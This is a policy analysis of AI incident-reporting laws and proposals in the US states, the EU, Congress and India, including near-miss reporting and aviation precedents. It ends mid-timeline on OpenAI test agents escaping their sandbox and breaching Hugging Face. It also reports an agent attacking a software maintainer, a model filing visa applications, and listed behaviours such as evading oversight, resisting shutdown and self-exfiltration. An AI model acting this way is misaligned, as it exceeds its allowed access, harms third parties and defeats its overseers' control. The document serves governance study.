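New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act differed more from California's law. According to CCIA, a trade group that had sought changes to SB 53, the act set its threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and required reports within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). The amendments became law in March 2026. IAPP's *The new frontier* says the amended act aligns neatly with California's law, although New York kept its shorter reporting deadline. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

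Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law uses the same computing threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires annual independent audits.

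A shorter deadline does not expand what companies must report, since a company with nothing reportable has no deadline to meet. Few companies are likely to have anything to report. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold, with about 30 projected to do so by 2027.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the three states also let developers meet certain state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. In California, those standards must be intended to address catastrophic risk, so CIRCIA, which Congress wrote for cyber incidents in general, would be a poor substitute.

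In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. His argument supports asking developers to disclose what they know, but leaves open whether they should wait for an injury before doing so.

### Whether a report would add anything

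Critics can object that harm this large doesn't need a reporting law. If an AI system helped kill more than 50 people or did $1 billion of damage, the police, the press and the victims would know long before a 15-day deadline expired.

The objection is weaker against the European health criterion or California's single-injury categories. A patient who stays in hospital because a model misread a scan will not make the news, and the hospital may not connect the stay to the model's error. Even after a large disaster, the public may know of the harm but not of the model's part in it. Health officials could trace an outbreak to a laboratory without learning that its operator had used a stolen model, while the developer might have records of the theft. A duty to report would require the developer to connect the theft to the outbreak, if it could.

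A formal report also puts some facts on record. Under SB 53, the developer must give the date, describe the incident plainly, explain why it qualifies and state whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Article 73 goes further by requiring the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Retraining a faulty model before then could destroy the best evidence of what caused an accident.

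Still, the hard part of applying a harm-based rule is establishing what caused the harm. A regulator can confirm a death from a death certificate, but deciding whether a model caused it may take months. The Californian trade groups objected to the 15-day limit, arguing that a company may not have all the facts by then. SB 53 partly addresses this concern by letting developers amend a report when they learn more.

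A high threshold also produces little evidence about how often things go wrong. The expert group that Newsom appointed after his veto recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, to learn as much as possible. SB 53 follows that structure, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If reportable incidents are very rare, the summary will contain very little. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study of how to carry out the law, concludes that California still needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

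Defenders can answer that the mandatory duty should stay narrow while voluntary channels collect reports of other incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices, so a government can have both. California's voluntary channel does little to fill the gap, though. It encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold, but it uses the same definition of an incident, which doesn't cover a theft of weights that causes no harm.

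A definition that requires serious harm can still help prevent further harm when injuries happen one at a time. If thousands of hospitals use the same diagnostic model, a report on the first injured patient can protect others, which is presumably why the Commission describes Article 73 as an early warning system. But if someone steals a frontier model, the first harm anyone notices could be catastrophic.

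## The view that some events count whether or not they do harm

A third view holds that some events are reportable even if they do no harm, and that lawmakers should write a short list of them in advance. Suppose a developer discovers that someone has copied the weights of its most capable model, but nobody has been injured and customers have noticed nothing. The developer would have to report the theft under this view, but not under a rule that requires serious harm.

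Public health already counts some events whether or not they do harm. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, wild poliovirus, SARS or a new type of influenza that infects people. It doesn't have to estimate the death toll first, because by the time it knew, the outbreak would be much harder to stop.

The same treatment suits the theft of model weights. The developer can fix the flaw in its network, but it can't delete the thief's copy or switch it off. The police and other companies can do more about the theft in the first few days than they can later. The developer may also know only about the theft, while the victims of a later attack may know only about the attack. Nobody then sees the whole path from the event to the damage, which Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international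 response?*, give as a reason to act before anyone has confirmed harm. A government that received reports from both the developer and the victims could connect the theft to the attack.

Economists have a related idea called quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. It matters most when a mistake would be permanent. An unnecessary report takes some staff time, but a late one may arrive when nothing can be done. This reasoning supports a short list of events that count regardless of harm, since few security events are as hard to reverse as the loss of a model's weights.

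### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

European law mixes this approach with the harm test. The AI Act calls the most capable general models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Article 55(1)(c) requires their providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". They must report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

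The article gives no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does, in its chapter on safety and security. The law firm summary act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives these limits for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the exfiltration of model weights;
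- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

A provider has to report a stolen model sooner than a death. This makes sense if the deadline reflects how much a quick response can still achieve rather than how bad the event is.

The Commission has published a template for these reports. The first report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. The provider also describes its response, recommends what the authorities should do, and notes anything it doesn't yet know. It then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns from the provider's monitoring, which can include data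 on near misses. The Commission states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal thinks it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

The template is poorly suited to the theft of model weights. It includes a question about who was harmed, though there may be no victim yet. The root cause analysis is supposed to describe the model outputs that led to the incident, but a thief can copy a model without it producing any output.

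The fit is poor because the Act and the Code do not quite agree. Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident must lead to one of the listed harms, and the theft of a file may not lead to any of them for months. A provider that did not report a theft could argue that Article 55 covers only serious incidents as the Act defines them, and that a voluntary code cannot widen a statute. On the wording alone, this is a good argument. The Commission wants providers to track early signs of a serious incident, because such evidence is easily lost, but a duty to keep records of a theft is weaker than a duty to report it within five days.

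The Code binds only the companies that sign it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting commitment. A company that hasn't signed must still meet the duty in Article 55 and show in some other way that it complies, but it has made no promise about stolen weights.

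Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a provider to restrict or withdraw one, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers enforce the Act, so the Commission could not fine a company simply for missing the Code's five-day limit. It would have to show a breach of Article 55. If a model were stolen, the Commission may find it easier to use Article 55(1)(d), which requires adequate cybersecurity for the model. It could then penalise the provider for the poor security that allowed the theft, even if the duty to report the theft remained in dispute.

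### The Moran bill and India's list

In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), that would set up a federal list. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have seven days to report, counted from when they know or reasonably believe that one of the following has occurred:

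- behaviour in which a model tries to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain access it is not supposed to have;
- unauthorised access to model weights, their theft, or an attempted theft with a credible prospect of success, as well as signs that the model is trying to copy itself out;
- capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or critical infrastructure, at a level that could pose serious risks;
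- evidence that a model, unprompted, can materially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for security or safety;
- capabilities that could help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that would otherwise be beyond them;
- a seriously dangerous event of any of these kinds that was likely to happen, and that something other than the developer's safeguards prevented;
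- anything else the Secretary adds by rulemaking.

The developer that found the theft on Monday would have until the following Monday to report it, even if no one had been hurt. The bill's exception for testing is narrower than the one in California's SB 53. The bill exempts bad behaviour that a developer provoked in an evaluation only if the model is not in production and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act in real use.

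Several entries on the list are capabilities rather than events. A capability has no date, so a developer may not know when its seven days begin. One test might suggest that a model can find serious software flaws, a second might contradict it, and a third might settle the question a month later. The phrase "reasonably believes" gives the developer considerable room to choose which test starts the seven days.

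The Secretary would have to require faster reports when there is an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, though the bill doesn't specify the number of hours. The Secretary would then have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders and the chairs of six committees. A developer that broke the law could owe up to $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

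The bill gives developers considerable protection in return. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and government bodies could not use it to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. They could still use it to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. It is unclear how these two provisions would apply to a report showing that a developer had guarded its weights carelessly, because making the company improve its security would prevent a risk but would also closely resemble regulation.

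Supporters see the limits as a strength. In a statement carried by the Gladewater Mirror, a Texas newspaper, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said the government needs "a reliable window" into models that are developing dangerous capabilities. He praised Moran for proposing one without dictating how companies innovate.

The House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June, and in July LegiScan's tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), listed one sponsor and no amendments. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. A second House text, the U.S. Congress' *The Frontier Act* (2026), dated 22 July 2026, would change less. It borrows California's term "critical safety incident" but counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and loss of control of the model, without requiring an injury.

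India has had a much broader list since 2022. Directions from CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, require organisations, not only frontier developers, to report attacks on AI systems within six hours. An Indian water company that found an outsider had tampered with its model's training records would have to meet that deadline, although it could probably report little more than that the records had changed. Moran's bill allows a week, so a developer would have more time to find out what a thief took, but the thief could also have a week to act before the theft was reported.

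### A list inside a longer test

Gomez and Machado ask when a government should involve other countries, which is a narrower question than when a company should report. Their framework takes an incident through eight steps:

1. Establish whether AI was a cause. If this is uncertain, the incident stays in the process while investigators look for evidence.
2. Check whether the incident falls within the framework's scope.
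3. Look for an immediate trigger. There are three: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the exfiltration of weights that would significantly help people misuse a model, when nobody has confirmed containment; and a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or shut down a system. Any one of them means escalation at once, without evidence of harm.
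4. Look for related incidents and assess them together. The time window is 30 days if they share a technical cause such as the same model, 60 days if they share a type of use or group of users, and 90 days if different models show the same behaviour.
5. Rate the harm from 1 to 5, where 1 is negligible, 2 minor, 3 substantial, 4 severe and 5 catastrophic. A 4 or 5 for any one kind of harm means escalation.
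6. Apply the cross-border test. Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if another country must act to contain it or if the harm is irreversible. Other harm that is spreading across borders produces an alert.
7. Escalate if permanent damage in one country has consequences in others.
8. Issue an alert for a near miss that would have been severe and could recur elsewhere. Discard anything that remains.

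The framework measures how permanent damage is with a variable *D*, the share of the change that nobody can undo. *D* is 0 if everything can return to its earlier state and 1 if nothing can. An assessor estimates it for four stages in turn: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring the technical state, and restoring the affected society. The assessor starts with the worst value consistent with the evidence and revises it later. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for every later stage by definition. This would seem to apply to a stolen model, because the developer has no control over the thief's copy.

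Gomez's team tried the framework on ten reported incidents. Five led to escalation:

- a hacking campaign in which a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries;
- sexualised images of real people that xAI's Grok produced without their consent, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak;
- psychological harm to chatbot users;
- a Russian military intelligence influence campaign;
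- a related effort to seed AI training data with propaganda.

Two incidents led to alerts. In one, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. In the other, an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer after he rejected its code. The team discarded an alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role, Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting.

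None of the ten cases met an immediate trigger, and none involved stolen weights. The team also wrote a variant of the ricin case in which an AI had helped make the poison. The weapons trigger applied to that variant, but a hypothetical case that matches the trigger's wording proves little. The exercise is therefore better evidence about the general questions than about the list of triggers.

Some of the general questions worked poorly. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm met the severity scale's description of level 4 in any category, although authorities in 12 jurisdictions had opened investigations into the images. Both cases escalated because the harm crossed borders, but nearly anything can pass that test. Read literally, it would escalate a chatbot error that slightly harmed one person in France and another in Spain. The team also discarded the military case as out of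 scope, although the framework excludes no field of use and the case would have had the highest severity of the ten.

### An incident as a weakened safety claim

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that providers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system to the public. The case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unacceptable national security risk. Ortega defines an incident as "any event which weakens a claim" in that case, rather than using a fixed list. The provider would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate with access to the model, and require every relevant provider to improve its security. Moran's bill gives the Secretary of Commerce no comparable power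 over companies that had no incident.

Ortega's definition can give different answers for the same theft, depending on why a provider's claim about its model is true. Suppose the provider claims that the model can't help a technically able person without security training to find and exploit software flaws. If the model lacks the skill, stealing the weights doesn't weaken the claim. If the claim is true only because the provider's safeguards block such requests, it no longer holds after the theft, since a thief who has the weights can train the safeguards away. The theft is more dangerous in the second case, and the definition identifies that case without anyone having listed it.

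The proposal also relies heavily on what the provider chose to claim. A company that writes a short, vague case makes few claims that an event could weaken, so an agency would have to review the cases before it could trust the reports. The proposal covers only systems in public use, so it leaves out a model that someone steals before its release.

Ortega defends the scheme by comparing AI with nuclear power, aviation and dual-use biology, meaning research that could also be used to cause harm. He calls these sectors "security-critical" because their worst cases could quickly kill thousands of people. For nuclear power he cites a 1975 American estimate of up to 3,000 early deaths and 60,000 later cancer deaths. For aviation he cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about 3,000 people, and for biology an estimate that a pathogen escaping from a laboratory could kill tens of millions.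 He expects AI to pose threats on this scale through biological weapons, attacks on power grids or loss of control, although he judged in March 2025 that systems in public use did not yet appear to pose much danger. He argues that the other three sectors all have clear criteria for an incident and count near misses or early signs of harm.

The comparison is a good argument for reporting quickly and before anyone dies, but a weaker one for Ortega's particular definition. A reactor operator can compare a pressure reading with a design limit, but no instrument measures whether a model can help an amateur hacker. Aviation and nuclear regulators also learned what belonged in their criteria from decades of smaller accidents. AI regulators have far fewer accidents to learn from, and companies hold much of the evidence about them.

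### What lists miss

A list covers only the events its drafters thought of, which is partly why CISA declined to limit reports to listed attack methods. Moran's list has no entry for the failure of an AI service that a hundred hospitals depend on, however long the outage lasts. Tampering with a diagnostic model might count as evidence that its weights were "materially compromised", but that phrase appears among the provisions on theft, and a company could reasonably conclude that it doesn't cover tampering. Lawmakers who start from the dangers of frontier models can easily overlook the failures that would most worry a utility or a hospital.

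Lists can also be too broad. An employee who briefly opens the wrong folder may have had unauthorised access to model weights. Gomez and Machado's trigger excludes most such cases because it depends on whether the model would significantly help people misuse it and whether anyone has confirmed containment. These conditions are sensible, but applying them requires some of the judgement that a list was supposed to remove.

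"Loss of control" is the hardest entry to apply. A report described on *All Governances Papers*, the publications page of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides it into three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but falls below the American government's threshold for a national event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. A law that uses the phrase has to specify the degree, because a duty to report that began at strict loss of control would never produce a report, while one that began at deviation could cover an agent that ignores a stop command for a minute and deletes some files.

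The term "loss of control" leaves a lot of room for interpretation, as the case of the agent that attacked the software maintainer shows. Gomez's team decided that this was not a loss of control because the developer could still intervene. But nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so it is hard to see how anyone could have confirmed that the developer could intervene. Another assessor could have applied the same trigger to the same facts and escalated the case at once.

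The usual reply to these complaints is that a regulator can revise a list. The last item in Moran's bill lets the Secretary of Commerce add new events by rulemaking, without returning to Congress, and the Secretary could use the same power to define terms and remove entries that produce useless reports. How well this works depends on how quickly the list can be revised. CISA's rule under CIRCIA was still unfinished more than four years after Congress passed the law. Adding one entry to a finished rule should take much less time than writing the first version, but the Secretary would normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments, and AI developers can release several new models in that time. The Code of Practice deals with this delay better because it combines named events with a general test of harm. If an unforeseen kind of failure kills someone, the provider has to report it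 within 10 days, even if it isn't on a list.

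## The view that near misses and warning signs should be reported

On a fourth view, an event's significance depends on what others could learn from it. Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent that finds a password in an old file and tries to use it to log in to a customer's live database. A monitor blocks the attempt, so nobody loses anything. But the developer now knows that its agents will use passwords they come across, and other developers may have the same problem without knowing it.

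Under California's SB 53, the developer would have to report the attempt only if the model had used deception to subvert its controls, and in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that a company often can't know either of these things without more information. Governments ask for incident reports to learn facts they don't yet have, and they will never learn many of those facts if a company has to report only after it has established the danger.

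Serious accidents may also be too rare to learn from. Suppose five developers each see 40 such attempts a year, and one attempt in 500 gets past the safeguards and does serious harm. That makes 200 attempts a year but only one serious accident every two and a half years. A regulator that hears only about the accidents has almost nothing to study. With reports of all 200 attempts, it could see which safeguards work and whether attempts are becoming more frequent. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that such records could show which events look alarming in testing but rarely lead to harm.

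### A low threshold with light duties

Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, would have developers report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. That could be something unexpected, a sign of advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or a failure of safety or security. The theft of a model would count even if it did no harm, and so would loss of control. The blocked login would probably count as a security failure, because the agent should never have been able to read the password.

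Arnold and Llerena can defend such a low threshold because the duties would be light. The state laws on frontier models require little more than a date and a brief summary, so a report takes the company very little work. They would reserve the narrower categories in today's laws for more demanding disclosures. They would also let companies report most events periodically, and require fast reports only for the few that need a quick response from the police or others. If a full report would distract staff from containing an incident, the company could send a short notice at once and the details later.

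Companies could anonymise and combine their reports, and clear confidentiality rules would protect their trade secrets. In return, agencies would get the power to investigate. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders couldn't tell how hard the test environment had been to escape, so they couldn't judge whether the incident mainly showed the developer's carelessness or the model's capabilities. They would need more than a date and a summary to judge that.

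The proposal also focuses on models that the public can't yet use. Developers usually have more capable models in house than the ones they sell, and may run them with fewer safeguards to test what they can do. Many near misses will therefore happen before release, when no customer can notice them.

The test's weakness is that a developer doesn't know what the government already knows. An engineer who has seen 50 blocked logins will find the next one unremarkable, even if no regulator has heard of any of them. Periodic reports help, because a company can give the total without deciding whether each attempt was surprising. Arnold and Llerena would also let an agency revise the reporting duty by rulemaking, and they expect some events to matter less once people understand them. An agency that used this power often would end up with a list of reportable events, probably longer than one Congress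 or the California legislature would write.

### Two definitions of a near miss

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim define an incident as an event that caused real-world harm or could have done so, and call the second kind a near miss. They use separate terms, "hazard" and "situation", for the conditions that come before an incident. In the example, the password in the old file is a hazard, which becomes a situation once an agent that can read the file starts work. The blocked login is the near miss, and the theft of customer records would have been the harm event.

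Wei and Heim don't claim that their definition is ready for use. Their study also leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise an AI system, so it would cover the agent's attempted login but not an outsider's failed attempt to alter a water company's training records.

Three American government agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published a narrower definition on 16 October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator imposed. A control near miss is an event that fell short of this but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

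A control incident need not harm anyone outside the company, so a control near miss can be two steps away from harm. In the example, the agent tried to exceed its limits and the monitor stopped it, so the attempt was a near miss at most. If the agent had reached the database and read nothing, the event could have been a control incident with no victim. The definition fits attacks badly because the agencies treat an agent that obeys an injected prompt as following instructions. A prompt injection that narrowly failed would therefore not count, even if other companies could learn a lot from it.

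The practices are voluntary. A developer that follows them meets its legal duties first, then shares what it has learned about incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026 for the AI governance think tank, would make near-miss reports compulsory. It recommends that policymakers:

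- extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
- include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions;
- specify what data developers must preserve;
- encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect those who report from some legal consequences;
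- require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure the whole industry learns the lessons.

Several jurisdictions already require incident reports, but Kara points out that the public learned of the recent breaches by AI agents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. California officials said the attack on Hugging Face fell below their state's threshold. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation, and developers don't have to share the lessons routinely.

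The recommendations on data and attribution matter more for near misses than for accidents, because the victim of an accident has its own evidence. After a near miss such as a blocked login, the developer may hold the only record, and it could delete the logs routinely.

Independent investigations would cost far more than the short reports Arnold and Llerena have in mind. The two proposals are compatible if investigators take up only a few cases, but somebody has to decide which near misses are "sufficiently serious" when there is no damage to measure. One possible test is how many safeguards were left. If the monitor that blocked the login was the last safeguard protecting the customer's data, the case deserves an investigation. If the database would also have rejected the old password, a line in the next periodic report is probably enough.

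### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976, collects reports of near misses and other safety problems. Pilots and air traffic controllers send the reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate aviation. NASA's analysts remove identifying details and send back the part of the form with the reporter's name, without keeping a copy. They then issue warnings about urgent dangers and publish lessons from the reports.

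The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, waives fines for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within 10 days, according to the AI company TinyFish. A pilot who has strayed from his assigned altitude therefore has a reason to report it, because the FAA may find out anyway and fine him. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that reported a blocked login attempt by its agent, but not one whose agent had stolen data.

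AI reporting has few of these features. TinyFish compares ASRS with SAFE, an alliance that collects reports of AI incidents. SAFE has no independent recipient and no formal protection for companies that disclose, and it has not yet carried out its plans to remove identities. NIST might be a reasonable neutral recipient, since it doesn't regulate AI developers, but the federal practices also direct the reports to an intelligence agency, and a company might hesitate to send that agency a candid account of its failures.

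AI developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed, through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from AI, found the details of how they use the agreement unclear.

Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI than in aviation. One airline pilot is hard to pick out among tens of thousands, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a useful description of a near miss might identify the model by its abilities even with the company's name removed. A reporting system for AI would therefore have to rely more on legal protection.

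Aviation also draws reports from individuals. Wei and Heim note that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, flight attendants, dispatchers and technicians. In a study they cite of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff submitted 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere. Most AI laws rely on a report from the company, but an engineer, a customer or a cloud provider might see something that the company's managers have missed or would prefer not to report.

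The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary AI incident hub, modelled partly on ASRS, that would initially accept both hazards and incidents as the OECD defines them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, credits much of aviation's safety to the study of past failures but warns that AI differs in important respects. One difference is that an aircraft design can stay in service for decades, while developers may replace a model within months. A lesson about passwords in old files will still apply after a model is replaced, but lessons about that model's quirks will go out of date quickly.

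### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law.

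OpenAI's use of the word "could" partly supports the near-miss view. The blocked login seems to qualify, because the agent tried to reach a customer's data. The rest of the wording is narrow and closely fits the attack on Hugging Face. It might exclude an agent that altered a hospital's records without reading them, or one that disabled only its own developer's monitoring. OpenAI's passage on conduct also calls for monitoring, but without a duty to report, monitoring would inform the developer and not the state.

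The request came ten days before California's legislative session ended, and no amendment appears to have followed. On 18 November the state published recommendations for further AI safety legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). Any change to SB 53 is now up to the new legislature.

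### The White House demand for reports

The White House went further on 9 October, at least in its language. Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. The Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, responded that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) published the statement in full.

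Read literally, the statement creates a broader duty than any of the state laws, since it requires no injury and applies to every AI company. But it doesn't define an incident, mention near misses or cite a statute. Curi and colleagues note that it also leaves enforcement and penalties unclear. The federal practices that followed a week later were voluntary, and the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reports. On 30 November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding what to report, when and how.

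By then the task force had begun to offer protection as well as make demands. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* reports that in November the task force urged federal agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. The Egyptian newspaper was relaying a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead describes the relief as meant for companies whose defences AI-driven attacks have overwhelmed. Relief of that kind would help victims of attacks but do little for a developer deciding whether to report its own near miss.

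### Objections to near-miss reporting

There is no agreed definition of a near miss. Whether the blocked login "could have" caused harm depends on whether the old password still worked, what the agent would have done next and whether another safeguard would have stopped it. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a slide deck that the industry body Frontier Model Forum prepared for a NIST workshop that May, urges governments to define incident reporting precisely. It also warns against information-sharing schemes that trigger reporting duties by accident. Under such a scheme, a developer that warned its competitors about the password problem might unintentionally admit to a reportable event.

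Supporters can reply that a vague definition does little harm when a mistaken report carries no penalty. A pilot doesn't need a precise definition to use ASRS, because reporting something trivial wastes half an hour at worst. The reply is much weaker if a company faces a fine for failing to report, as it would if lawmakers simply added near misses to SB 53. Lawmakers could instead require reports of only a few recognisable events, such as an agent's attempt to leave its test environment, and leave the rest to voluntary reports with legal protection.

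A duty to report near misses gives developers a reason not to look for them, just as a duty to report test findings would penalise the most thorough tester. Hoefer points out that a developer's reports could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the developer knew and when. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid the duty by assessing less. The monitoring that OpenAI proposed for California would work the same way.

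Safe harbours address the fear of lawsuits, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommended them in 2024. Their drawback is that people harmed by a company may need the reported facts to hold it responsible. Wei and Heim found that systems designed for both learning and accountability are rare in practice, and suggest that a government may need separate systems for the two. Aviation partly separates them by removing the protection after an accident. This would be harder to do for AI, since a developer may not know for months whether an agent's actions harmed anyone.

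The remaining objection is that reports would help attackers. A good account of a near miss explains how something almost got past a company's safeguards, and a government database of such accounts would be worth stealing. But keeping the accounts secret leaves every other developer with the same weakness exposed, and an attacker may find it without help. Security researchers already tell the maker about a software flaw first and publish the details once a fix is available. AI developers could do the same with a password left in a file. This would work less well for a weakness in how models behave, which a developer may not be able to fix before another company's agents run into it. In that case, an agency might warn the other developers privately and publish only the number of cases.

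## Whether a breach by a developer's own AI agents counts

Most laws on security incidents are written for cases where an outsider attacks an organisation, which then reports the attack. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, although nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Hugging Face knew what it had lost but not who had attacked it, and the records that could explain the attack were at OpenAI, which didn't yet know it had happened.

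### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI already sold a version of it. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it never intended to release publicly. The company had switched off some safeguards that normally block hacking so the results would show the models' full ability. The agents left their test environment, reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

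According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for its cloud accounts, its private network and its staff messaging system. They got from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company had finished its assessment, describes access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

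Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the incident also affected a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and that the agents used someone's account on another, unnamed service. Modal confirmed that its own platform had not been compromised.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models and let OpenAI remove confidential details. It also had to rely on AI agents to read much of the evidence, and warns that these agents often made mistakes.

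The two companies' accounts give this order of events:

- **27 June:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to activity by test agents inside its research systems. The staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
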